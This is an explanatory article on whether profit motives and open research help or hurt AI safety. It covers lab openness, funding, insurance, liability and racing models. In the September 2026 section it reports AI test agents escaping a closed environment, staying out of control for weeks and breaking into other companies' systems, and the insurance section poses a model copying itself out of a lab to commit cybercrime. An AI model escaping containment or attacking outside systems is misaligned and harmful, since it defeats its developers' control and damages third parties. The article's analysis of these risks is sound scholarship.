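# Commercial Incentives, Openness and Safety in AI Research

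## What the question is and how it arose

Companies carry out most of the research behind the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They compete for customers, investors and staff, and their decisions about what to build, how long to test it and how much to publish affect what they earn. AI researchers, economists and philosophers disagree about whether commercial pressures can promote safety, and about whether more open research would help or do harm. The dispute took its present form around 2015. It mainly concerns frontier labs, the companies and institutes that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

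### Research, incentives and other people's costs

Safety research is work meant to stop AI systems causing serious harm through error, misuse or the pursuit of unintended goals. Capability research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more. Much work does both. After the main training of GPT-4, OpenAI spent about six months adjusting the model to make it safer and easier to use, partly using feedback from human reviewers, according to *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’* (Kahn, 2023). Anyone measuring how much safety research a company does has to decide whether to count such work.

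A commercial incentive is a gain or loss in revenue, funding or market position that follows from a company's choice. It can encourage or discourage work on safety. A hospital that refuses to buy an error-prone model gives its maker a reason to fix the errors, while a rival with a release planned for next month gives the maker a reason to cut testing short.

Much of the argument rests on two ideas from economics, and a valley full of wood stoves illustrates both. Ten households heat with wood, and the smoke drifts over all of them. Suppose a filter costs $100 and spares each household, the buyer's included, $20 worth of coughing and dirty laundry. One filter then does $200 of good for $100. The buyer, however, pays $100 and gets back $20, and the other $180 goes to the neighbours. That $180 is an externality: a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on people other than the one who chooses.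 (The smoke is an externality too, a harmful one.)

If all ten households buy filters, each comes out $100 ahead. But a household that buys nothing while the other nine pay comes out $180 ahead, and a household that buys alone loses $80. Each household saves money by not buying, whatever its neighbours do, so nobody buys and all ten miss out on the $100 gain. This is a collective action problem: each member of a group does best for itself by making a choice that, when everyone makes it, leaves the whole group worse off than it could have been.

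A lab that holds back a new model for six months of safety work is in a position similar to that of the household with the filter. It bears the cost of the delay, while much of the benefit goes to people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. The delay costs more in a race, where arriving before rivals brings an extra reward. But unlike a smoky stove, which does not lose its owner any business, a model that leaks private data or invents legal cases may well lose its maker sales, so the company bears some of the harm it causes. Much of the two sides' dispute about profit concerns how much of that harm the company bears, and whether this holds for rare catastrophes as well as everyday faults.

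### Kinds of openness

Openness here means making something about AI development public, and there are several things a developer can make public. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, published in 2017, distinguished these:

- Source code: the programs with which a developer builds, trains and runs a system.
- Science: the algorithms, findings and ideas that come out of research, usually in papers and conference talks.
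- Data: the material from which a system learns.
- Safety techniques: methods for keeping systems under control, along with what the developer knows about their risks.
- Capabilities: what the systems can do at present, and what the developer expects them to do next.
- Goals: what the organisation wants to achieve, how it plans to get there and who governs it.

He wrote that openness is "not a binary variable", since a lab can be open in one of these respects and closed in another, and open to different degrees in each. He pointed out that even the most open labs of the time could have gone further, for example by putting always-on webcams and microphones in the office so that outsiders could follow research conversations and management meetings. He viewed openness about safety techniques and goals favourably, but was much more guarded about openness in code and science.

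The AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, grouped the same material under two headings, technical information (papers, data, code) and strategic information (goals, forecasts, the membership of ethics boards). Papers and data seemed to her less dangerous to share than code, because it is hard to rebuild a working system from a description of it. A developer might even publish the code that defines a system's aim and withhold the code that makes the system good at achieving it, so that the public could check the aim without acquiring the system.

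Neither list has a separate entry for weights, which have since become the centre of the public argument. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are adjusted in training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer may still keep everything else private, including the training data, the training code, the results of safety tests and the plans for the next model. A researcher who downloads the weights can measure how easily a bad actor could strip out the model's refusals to help with dangerous requests, but may be unable to find out which documents the model learned the dangerous material from, because that requires the training data. Some companies do the reverse, explaining their methods in a detailed paper but never releasing the weights. Calling a model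 "open" without saying in which respect therefore leaves most of the questions about safety unanswered.

### OpenAI's promise to publish, and its retreat

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and others launched OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Commercial labs also shared research at that time. Bostrom noted that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online. The complaint was that commercial interests ultimately guided this research, as Fortune (2015) put it on the day of the launch. OpenAI (2015) said it aimed to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", strongly encouraged its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and promised to share any patents with the world. Its backers committed $1 billion, and it expected to spend only a tiny fraction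 of that in the next few years.

In private the founders were already less committed to openness. Within a month of the launch, Sutskever, the research director, wrote to Musk that it would make sense to become "less open" as the company got closer to building AI, and that "open" meant everyone should share in the benefits, which did not require sharing the science. Musk answered "Yup", according to OpenAI (2024), which published the exchange during a lawsuit Musk had brought. Sutskever worried that an unscrupulous group with a great deal of hardware could use published work to build something unsafe. Openness in those years was partly motivated by commercial incentives. Sutskever added, in a passage that VentureBeat quoted, that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Bostrom had made the same observation about the whole industry, that talented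 researchers want to publish to build their reputations, so a lab that lets them publish can hire better people.

According to OpenAI's later account, its leaders calculated in early 2017 how much computing power advanced AI might need and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, far short of the announced $1 billion. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it still published most of its AI research, but expected to publish less in future because of "safety and security concerns" and to share more safety, policy and standards work instead. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, the first step towards its present form as a public benefit corporation. Microsoft initially invested $1 billion in the subsidiary and had invested more than $13 billion by 2024, according to The Conversation.

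OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* made the change plain to outsiders in March 2023. OpenAI published the model's scores on dozens of exams, a long account of its risks, and a software framework that outsiders could use to test models. It withheld the model's size, hardware, computing power, data and training method. The report includes charts showing that OpenAI could predict the model's performance in advance, but they give computing power only relative to GPT-4's, so readers can see the shape of the curve but not the amount used. In Bostrom's terms, the company was fairly open about capabilities, partly open about safety, and closed about most of the science and the data.

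OpenAI gave two reasons for the secrecy in the report, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Sutskever, by then chief scientist, told Kahn that the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment", and that safety would become an important reason later, once models could do more harm. Silicon Republic reported that he told another outlet the company had been "wrong" to share its research in the past and that open-sourcing AI was "just not wise". Five years earlier, the charter had predicted that OpenAI would publish less, but had given only safety and security as the cause. Outsiders usually cannot tell which motive is behind a company's secrecy, since either could lead it to withhold research, but in this case a senior insider said that it was mainly competition, at least in 2023.

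*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), OpenAI's current statement of principles, contains no promise to publish research. Altman now regards the company's early nervousness about releasing the weights of GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor of GPT-4, as "a misplaced worry". Euronews (2026) noted that the new principles also omit the charter's commitment to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. Altman does expect periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

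### The money now at stake

The sums raised in 2015 were very small compared with today's. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering to date, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026). The offering price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and its market value reached $1.75 trillion by the end of the day. Further shares and a separate private sale brought the total raised to about $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The buyers in the private sale included Google and Microsoft, which sell their own AI models.

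Revenue has grown at a similar pace. Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* gives Anthropic's figures from its official filing: $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025, and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI expects $35 billion for the whole of 2026, though the two companies count sales through partners differently. Investors recently valued OpenAI at $1.3 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*, which also reports the $35 billion forecast. These valuations assume much more growth. Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on Anthropic's share sale, projects that Anthropic's revenue will be $636 billion in 2030. William Blair, a bank with no part in the sale, projects $414 billion. A safety measure that slowed sales for a year would put some of that growth at risk.

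The labs rely on the companies that build the data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the planned capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. They spent over $210 billion of it between July and September, 84% more than in the same months of 2025. These four and Oracle have also promised more than $3 trillion in future payments, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *AI 基建掀起军备竞赛*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. But that total covers as many as 30 years and includes items such as Meta's consumer hardware and licences for films and other content. Shareholders have begun to ask when they will see a return. Over the past year Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, went from a surplus of $14.8 billion to a deficit of $42.4 billion, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report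 card* (Chittum, 2026). The company's shares fell about 7% after its October results, which also missed analysts' forecasts.

In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, the journalist Madison Mills (2026) draws the pessimistic conclusion that speed is more profitable than caution for AI labs. Goldman Sachs expects the world to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and Mills argues that the labs must outpace one another to earn a profit on that investment. Mills also quotes people who disagree. Some, including President Trump, point to the civil or criminal liability that a company would face for an unsafe product. An executive at the software company Palantir believes that people can work out how to expand AI safely, and that open models are one way to do it.

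### The alarm of September 2026

Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* describes the week in September 2026 when the argument reached a wide public. At the start of the week, OpenAI's researchers were celebrating because an internal model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The company had tried the problem after hearing rumours that Anthropic had solved it first. On Tuesday Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, saying that his employer and its competitors were building self-improving tools that could destroy humanity. Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. His figure is one expert's judgement rather than a measurement, but he gave it when his employer was about to sell shares.

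Recent incidents had prompted the fear. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a closed test environment. Investigators later agreed that the company had lost control of more than 1,200 of them for weeks, and that some had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its own test agents had attacked outside companies. By the Saturday of that September week, Altman, Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each agreed that development needed to slow down. Altman and Amodei also promised outside evaluators early access to their systems. Trump suggested that the executives had other motives, and some sceptics thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had financial reasons to delay their share sales. Anthropic went ahead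 with its sale ten weeks later.

### Four positions

Most participants in the debate hold one of four positions, or a mixture of them.

- Profit can pay for safety: customers and investors reward companies whose systems they can trust, and the revenue pays for research that nobody else could afford.
- Competition for profit crowds out safety: while the reward goes to whoever arrives first and much of the harm falls on others, each company will do less safety work than all of them would prefer.
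- Development should be open: when developers publish code, weights and findings, more people can find and repair faults, and no small group of companies controls the technology.
- Developers should share safety work and withhold capabilities: methods for making systems safe should go to everyone, while the knowledge that makes systems more powerful should stay with those who can handle it carefully.

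These answer two different questions, one about money and one about publication, so two people who both fear competition may still disagree about whether to release a model's weights. Several of their disagreements are about facts. People who trust the profit motive expect companies to put substantial effort into safety research, and to keep their promises and respect their legal structures when safety costs money. People who fear competition expect little of either. Supporters of open development think that open releases have helped people who study and repair AI systems more than people who abuse them, while supporters of withholding capabilities think that abusers will benefit more as models improve. People in every camp disagree about whether technical standards and outside audits change what a company does or only what it writes down, and about whether rivals can work together on safety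 while they compete for customers. Both sides cite older industries in which competitors shared what they knew about accidents, but they disagree about how closely AI resembles those industries.

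## The case that profit can pay for safety

In 2020 Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. Amodei had helped discover that AI systems improve when developers train them with more data and computing power. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, he worried that this finding, combined with market incentives, could undermine safety. He now argues that market incentives can also support it. Kahn (2025) reports in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that the company soon found what Dario Amodei calls "synergies" between its safety work and the models that businesses want to buy. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, made the same case to business students, saying that "most businesses are not looking to have models that are unsafe," according to The Stanford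 Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility*.

Founders of companies that sell safety products hold a similar view, as do some economists and legal scholars who study accidents. They describe four ways profit could pay for safety, none of which requires a company to be public-spirited: customers pay more for reliable models, accidents lose a company money and damage its reputation, insurers charge careless companies more, and sales fund research on the strongest models.

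### Customers who pay for reliability

A bank that puts a chatbot on its website wants it to follow instructions, keep account details private and never make up a refund policy. Safety researchers want similar things. They study how to make a model do what people intend (alignment) and how to work out why it produced a given answer (interpretability). According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Dario Amodei argues that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that avoiding disaster requires such models too. If he is right, a bank that pays extra for reliability also pays for progress toward avoiding disaster.

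He told Kahn that a company that sells to consumers tends to end up selling their attention to advertisers, which gives it a reason to make its products addictive. A company that sells to businesses has less reason to do so.

There is some evidence that buyers care about safety. An executive at the software company Salesforce told Kahn that its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. Public safety tests by independent organisations supported that view. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic also reported $3.1 billion in revenue from businesses that build products on its models, compared with $2.9 billion for OpenAI, although ChatGPT had far more users.

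But the same customers had other reasons to buy. The design company Figma chose Claude for one product because it wrote better code, and Microsoft found it better at spreadsheets and presentations. Kahn concludes that Claude was winning business customers largely because it performed better at tasks they cared about. Price also mattered, since rival models were considerably cheaper. An IBM executive said a product his company had built partly on Claude would probably have been too expensive if it had used only Claude. We therefore can't tell from the sales figures how much of Anthropic's growth came from safety.

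Customers' wants can also differ from the public's needs, since a fraudster wants a reliable model as much as a bank does. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) separates product accidents, which hurt a company's customers, from non-product accidents, which hurt outsiders. A coding tool that introduces a bug and shuts down a client's systems causes a product accident. A model that copies itself out of a laboratory during testing and commits cybercrimes causes a non-product accident. Trout expects competition to lead companies to invest considerably in preventing frequent product accidents. A developer that stopped its models from inventing facts could sell them to banks and other cautious buyers that now hold back. He expects much less investment in preventing rare catastrophes, because preventing an event that may never happen wins few sales in the short term.

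Anthropic's leaders acknowledge some of the difficulty. Daniela Amodei told the students that a new tension had emerged over how fast to release models as they grow more capable. Her brother, Dario, conceded in a podcast interview that the company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*).

### Tsoy's model of the supply chain

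Most businesses get AI through a chain in which a provider trains a general model and other firms build products on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) works out how much the provider and these firms would each spend on safety if they cared only about profit. Its example is competing travel agencies that all use the same provider's model to answer customers. The model cuts their costs, but it sometimes gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation.

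The two kinds of company have these profits:

- Provider's profit = access fees − cost of running the model − provider's safety spending
- Firm's profit = sales − production costs − safety-related costs − access fee − firm's safety spending

The provider pays nothing when an accident happens. It gains from safety only because the firms will pay a higher fee for a safer model.

A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

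c = a + b/n^β

Here n is the amount of safety training data behind the firm's system, a is the cost that would remain with unlimited safety data, and b is the extra cost when n is 1. The exponent β sets how quickly the extra cost shrinks as the data grow. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the extra cost. Tsoy chose this form because machine-learning researchers have found that errors tend to fall this way as training data increase. A firm's own data count in full towards n, while the provider's data count for less because they are less relevant to the firm's business.

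The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates a fee with each firm separately. Each firm then decides how much safety data to add for its own use, and finally the firms compete for customers.

To illustrate Tsoy's formulas with invented numbers, suppose ten travel agencies sell holidays that are fairly close substitutes (0.5 on his scale from 0 to 1), and β is 1. Accidents reduce an agency's profit by $40 million divided by n, the number of safety examples it has, and each example costs it $10. When an agency makes its chatbot safer, its costs fall and it can take business from the others. With these numbers, the nine rivals together lose $3 for every $4 that the agency gains, so an owner of all ten would gain only a quarter as much as the agency does.

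| Safety examples per agency | Accident losses plus data costs, as a single agency counts them | The same, per agency, as an owner of all ten would count them |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $85,000 | $25,000 |
| 1,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| 2,000 | $40,000 | $25,000 |
| 4,000 | $50,000 | $42,500 |

Each agency does best with 2,000 examples, while the owner of all ten would stop at 1,000, so competition has doubled the spending on safety. The agencies would keep more profit if they all agreed to spend less, but any one of them would gain by breaking the agreement. This is a collective action problem like the one with the households and their smoke filters, except that here the public benefits from it.

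The extra spending may be worthwhile. If customers' gains from cheaper and more plentiful holidays count as well as profits, the best level in this case is about 1,940 examples, close to what the agencies choose. Under Tsoy's formulas, two agencies always spend less than is best by that broader measure. More competitors can also reduce spending in absolute terms, because each firm has less business over which to spread the cost. The result therefore supports competition among AI's users only up to a point.

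The provider has a different problem, because it has to recover its spending through fees. Suppose it can produce general safety examples for 10 cents each, and that 250,000 of them help every agency as much as 500 of the agency's own. They would cost the provider $25,000 and save each agency $5,000, or $50,000 altogether. If the agencies pay a flat subscription and the two sides bargain as equals, the provider gets half of the savings, $25,000, and only breaks even. It earns the most, $6,250, by producing only 62,500 examples. The industry's net gain is then $18,750 instead of $25,000. The agencies would all be better off if they paid the provider to produce more, but each negotiates alone, after the provider has already spent the money.

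In this example, the provider's low spending wastes money but makes no one less safe, because each agency buys enough data to reach 2,000 either way. Safety can suffer when firms add no safety training to the provider's, which Tsoy finds is possible when there are many firms. That case seems closer to small businesses that use a chatbot without training it further.

Tsoy covers what he calls lower-impact errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophes. He also assumes that the AI model doesn't let one firm drive the others out of business. He argues that adding rival providers would lower fees but leave safety spending unchanged. However, providers in his analysis can't gain by releasing a product before their rivals, and that incentive is the main concern of the economists who model AI development as a race. His argument is most useful as evidence about the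 everyday faults of AI products, but it is theoretical, and he didn't test it against what companies spend.

### Reputation and damages

Accidents matter to Tsoy's firms because the firms lose customers or pay penalties. Firms can also lose money in court. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors whose books it had taken from pirated libraries, and Kahn notes that losing in court might have bankrupted the company. The case concerned copyright, but it shows that a lawsuit can threaten a frontier lab's survival.

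Tsoy finds that moving part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, which trains the model, would change nothing, because the provider would raise its fees to match. Adding new liability has two opposite effects. It makes each accident more expensive, so prevention is worth more, but it also makes the business less profitable, so companies gain less by investing in it. The first effect is stronger when more safety training would prevent the accidents.

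Liability gives a company less reason to prevent harm when the damage could exceed its assets. Suppose a company with $5 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected harm is $500 million, so a precaution that removes the risk for $100 million is well worth buying. But the company can't lose more than its $5 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million, and it saves money by skipping the precaution. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Trout cites studies of environmental accidents that found strong evidence of this problem.

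Trout asked which AI companies could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. He thought that many start-ups would go bankrupt, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might survive with investors' support. Anthropic's share sale has since probably made it able to survive a loss of that size. But the harm could far exceed what insurers could cover. A pandemic engineered with AI's help could cost trillions, and if AI killed everyone, nobody could sue. Governments might also rescue an important company or pay for part of the clean-up, which further reduces what the company expects to lose.

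Trout was surprised to conclude that the race for market share, the overconfidence of founders, and the reputation that all the labs share are bigger problems at the large labs than inability to pay for an accident. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of one. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry. A careless AI lab could damage its competitors' reputations in the same way. Because it would bear only part of that damage, it has too little reason to prevent it.

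### When insurance makes companies careful

An insurer that covers a company's accidents has a reason to inspect the company, charge more for dangerous practices and refuse cover to the worst applicants. The company, in turn, can lower its premium by taking precautions. A manager under pressure for quarterly results is more likely to notice a premium that is due every year than a disaster that may never happen. Insurers also pay for safety research. American car insurers, for example, fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash.

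But insurance also makes accidents cheaper for the company that causes them, which can make it less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance improves safety only if the insurer's demands outweigh this effect. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI systems and so has an interest in the answer, reviewed examples from many industries and found that insurers' demands only sometimes do. Some insurers have helped clients hide damaging information or complete box-ticking exercises, because avoiding a lawsuit was cheaper than avoiding the harm.

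He expects insurance to work best under these conditions:

- The insurer specialises in the risk. Trout thinks mutuals, which belong to the companies they insure, are particularly good at keeping moral hazard in check.
- The possible losses are large enough that the insurer can't afford to learn from a series of claims and has to study the danger beforehand.
- The policyholders are a few big companies, because close inspection costs too much when the clients are small.
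- The law is stable and says clearly who must pay. Strict liability, under which a company pays even if nobody proves it was negligent, leaves less room to escape through legal argument.
- The insurer can keep the benefit of its own safety research. If many insurers compete, each may wait for another to pay for it.

The AI insurance market currently meets few of them. According to Trout, existing policies probably cover most small accidents, such as false information from a chatbot, though insurers have begun to write AI exclusions. Start-ups and established insurers such as Munich Re have begun to sell specific cover for small and medium-sized product accidents. Policies almost always exclude failures of critical infrastructure and nuclear harms, and they limit what the insurer pays for any one claim. The economy is therefore largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe, which is where Trout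 thinks insurers could do the most good.

He doesn't expect the market to fix this. A company that couldn't pay for a disaster has little reason to buy insurance against it, and an overconfident founder sees no need for it. He proposes that governments require the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer or mutual. Developers would not be allowed to meet the requirement through an insurer owned by just one of them. A mutual could also pay for safety research that no developer would fund alone, since its members would share the cost and the results.

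Trout's version of insurance depends on a new law, which makes it a weaker argument for leaving safety to the market than it first appears. It also depends on insurers being able to price a danger with no history of claims. Trout finds that they can generally price known risks that they can't measure well, but struggle with dangers nobody has thought of. No commercial insurer can cover human extinction, but Trout argues that precautions against a $20 billion accident may also reduce the chance of something worse. This is plausible where both have the same cause, such as an AI agent escaping its developer's control.

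### Revenue for research on the strongest models

Some safety research requires access to the most capable models, which cost billions of dollars to train. Anthropic's leaders argue that a lab must be able to build such systems if it wants to learn how they fail and influence how the industry builds them. Donations are unlikely to be enough. One per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 would be more than twice what OpenAI's nonprofit raised from all its donors.

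Selling a model also lets a company see how people misuse it. Kahn reports that Anthropic has a team that investigates suspicious users, and that by late 2025 it had caught Chinese hackers using Claude against infrastructure networks in Vietnam and North Korean fraudsters using it to get jobs at American companies. A laboratory without customers would have had no such cases to study. Anthropic also uses separate AI models to check customers' requests and Claude's answers for dangerous material. Its business gives it a reason to develop these filters and a place to try them.

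The weakness of this argument is that the sales that pay for safety researchers also pay for faster capability research. Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, told Kahn that the company makes products for particular professions only if they help solve a difficult part of general intelligence or speed up progress towards superhuman AI. Its programming tool, Claude Code, met the second condition because it could help write the code for future models. The company also depended on investors. In 2025 it was on course to spend $2.8 billion more cash than it took in, and investors covered the difference in the expectation of growth.

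Even a rich lab may spend too little on safety research. Trout points out that the lab pays the full cost at the start, while its competitors can use many of the results. He expects companies to keep improving methods they already use in products, such as training models on people's ratings of their answers. He is more doubtful that they will fund research into entirely new ways of building safe systems, which may take years and help rivals as much as the company that paid for it.

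### Companies that sell safety

Founders of for-profit safety companies apply the argument outside the frontier labs. Their companies can sell tests that look for faults in a model, software that monitors an AI agent and stops it from doing damage, or filters that block attempts to trick a chatbot. A business that uses AI can add these tools to its own systems without waiting for the model's developer to act.

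The founders claim several advantages over charities and universities. Investors have far more money than the few foundations that support AI safety. A company also finds out quickly whether its product is useful, because customers stop paying if it isn't, whereas a grant can support a mistaken research project for years. And a government can more easily require a precaution once businesses can buy it. Their favourite precedent is cybersecurity, where companies began to spend heavily on protection as break-ins became more expensive, and a large industry grew up to provide it.

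Critics reply that customers pay to solve their own problems. A hospital will buy software that stops its AI system from leaking patients' records, because it would have to deal with the leak. It has much less reason to pay for research that makes a worldwide catastrophe slightly less likely, since nearly all the benefit would go to others. A start-up that set out to reduce the risk of catastrophe may then move to whatever sells, and it may keep its discoveries secret to protect its business. Defenders answer that a secret discovery is better than none, and that a start-up is sometimes right to change its plan because the first one was wrong. The second answer is persuasive when the customer is the person at risk, but when the risk falls mainly on other people, a lack of sales is little evidence that the work wasn't worth doing.

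## The case that competition for profit crowds out safety

Three OpenAI researchers, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), explained in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* how competition could lead AI companies to do less safety work than any of them wanted. The researchers accepted much of the argument for the profit motive, and thought a company that was certain to be the first to build some system would have good reason to make it safe. But they worried that having rivals could weaken that reason.

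Suppose two labs each plan six months of testing, and the first to release its model will win most of the customers. One lab cuts its testing to three months. The other now expects to come second, so it cuts to two, and the first cuts again. By the time both have stopped testing, each has about the same chance of winning as at the start, but both models are more dangerous, so the labs would have done better to keep the six months. Askell and colleagues wrote that, in the worst case, companies could cut safety until even winning was barely worth it.

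Some collective action problems between companies are good for the public. A price war is one, and so is the contest between Tsoy's travel agencies, which spend more on safety than they would if they could agree not to compete on it. Competition raises safety if customers move to the more reliable product, but lowers it if they move to whichever comes out first.

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they don't generally compete by skipping safety trials. Askell and colleagues thought the likeliest explanation was that regulation, liability and market pressure make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. These set a minimum that no company can profitably go below. In AI the minimum is lower, because buyers can't inspect a complex model, its own developer may be unable to measure how dangerous it is, and few laws are specific to AI. (There are more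 such laws now than in 2019.)

The second International AI Safety Report, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes a similar problem. Companies have less reason to prevent harm that is delayed, spread over many people, hard to trace or, as with fake sexual images, borne by people who never bought the product. A lab that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Liability may not correct this, because a model's developer, the firm that built an application on the model and its user may all have contributed to the harm, and outsiders often know too little about the developer's precautions to say which decision caused it. Bengio and colleagues say only that markets "may" create these incentives. They found limited evidence on whether several leading developers' voluntary safety measures work in the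 long term.

The argument also depends on an advantage to arriving early, which Askell and colleagues acknowledged may not exist. A company that comes second can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait until the law is clearer. Some studies of other industries have found that latecomers often do better. Anthropic's success against the older OpenAI suggests that an early lead in AI is not always permanent. But if customers switch to whichever model is best that month, every lab has to keep up every month, and the pressure to shorten testing remains even if no lead lasts.

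### Five factors that make cooperation easier

A lab that is deciding whether to be careful has to guess what its rival will do. Let *p* be the probability, in the lab's view, that the rival will be careful. The lab gets *a* if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone is careless, and *d* if both are careless. Askell and colleagues showed that being careful is the better choice when

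p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

As an invented example, let *a* be 10, *b* 2, *c* 12 and *d* 5. Carelessness is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so the lab would be careless even if it fully trusted its rival to be careful. If fines or lost customers reduce *c* to 8, being careful becomes the better choice when the lab is more than 60% sure that its rival will be careful too. The table shows how each of the five factors helps.

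| Factor | Change in the example | Confidence the lab needs in its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Low advantage: a careless lab gains less from a careful rival | *c* falls from 12 to 8 | More than 60%, where before no level was enough |
| Shared upside: both gain more when both are careful | With *c* at 8, *a* rises from 10 to 11 | More than 50% |
| Low exposure: a lab loses less when it alone is careful | With *c* at 8, *b* rises from 2 to 4 | More than 33% |
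| Shared downside: both do worse when both are careless | With *c* at 8, *d* falls from 5 to 3 | More than 33% |
| High trust: the lab has more confidence in its rival | *p* itself rises | The same as before, but easier to reach |

When two labs are nearly level, a few weeks saved on testing may decide which one leads. This makes carelessness more tempting and trust harder to sustain. Askell and colleagues cited OpenAI's promise to assist a safety-conscious rival that was close to success as a way to avoid this situation. OpenAI has since dropped that promise from its principles.

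Cooperation is easier in the real industry than the table implies. Labs face the same rivals repeatedly, so a lab that cheats can expect retaliation. Labs also employ people who care whether their products hurt anyone. Askell and colleagues treated companies as if they cared only about profit to examine a bad case, but warned that treating companies this way can make them behave this way.

### Gan's racing condition

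*The Role of Cooperation* does not estimate how strong these pressures are. Gan (2026) tried to do so for a possible future in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. He models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

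A lab that puts more into capability research finishes the period earlier, so it gets its money sooner and has a better chance of winning a prize, which represents commercial leadership. But this leaves the lab less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

Gan measures danger by the hazard, the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet. Added up over a year, a hazard of 1% a month gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, which means about an 11% chance of catastrophe. Delay reduces the danger because safety knowledge builds up. In his main case, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. But each month of delay also adds danger, because people spend another month exposed to existing models.

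The condition for a racing lab to accept another month of delay uses these symbols:

- V is the value of a month: the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, after subtracting the extra exposure.
- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of its value that a lab loses by receiving its money a month later.
- κ (the Greek letter kappa) measures how much a head start helps. A lead of one month multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize against any one rival by e^κ.
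- π (pi, which here has nothing to do with circles) is the prize's share of everything the labs together stand to gain. They keep the rest whoever wins.

Each lab accounts for 1/N of the industry's hazard, so a lab that waits alone for a month lowers the total by V/N. It loses r because its money comes later. It also loses κ(N − 1)π/N, the value of the improved odds that it hands to its N − 1 rivals. It accepts the delay if V/N is at least as large as these two losses together. Multiplying everything by N gives the racing condition:

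V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Under a common rule all the labs wait together, and the hazard falls by the full V. Nobody gains on anybody else, so the κ term disappears. The labs as a group accept the delay if

V ≥ r

Gan's main case has three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a κ of 0.075 and a π of 0.5. With this κ, a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of the prize instead of 33%. The racing condition comes to

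3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%

In Gan's calculation, where κ is slightly above 0.075, a racing lab will accept a month's delay only if the delay reduces the hazard by at least 8.3%. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25% is enough, so the racing lab requires a reduction 33 times as large. Of the 8.3%, 0.25 points come from the ordinary loss from waiting, 0.5 from each lab's disregard for the danger it creates for the other two, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

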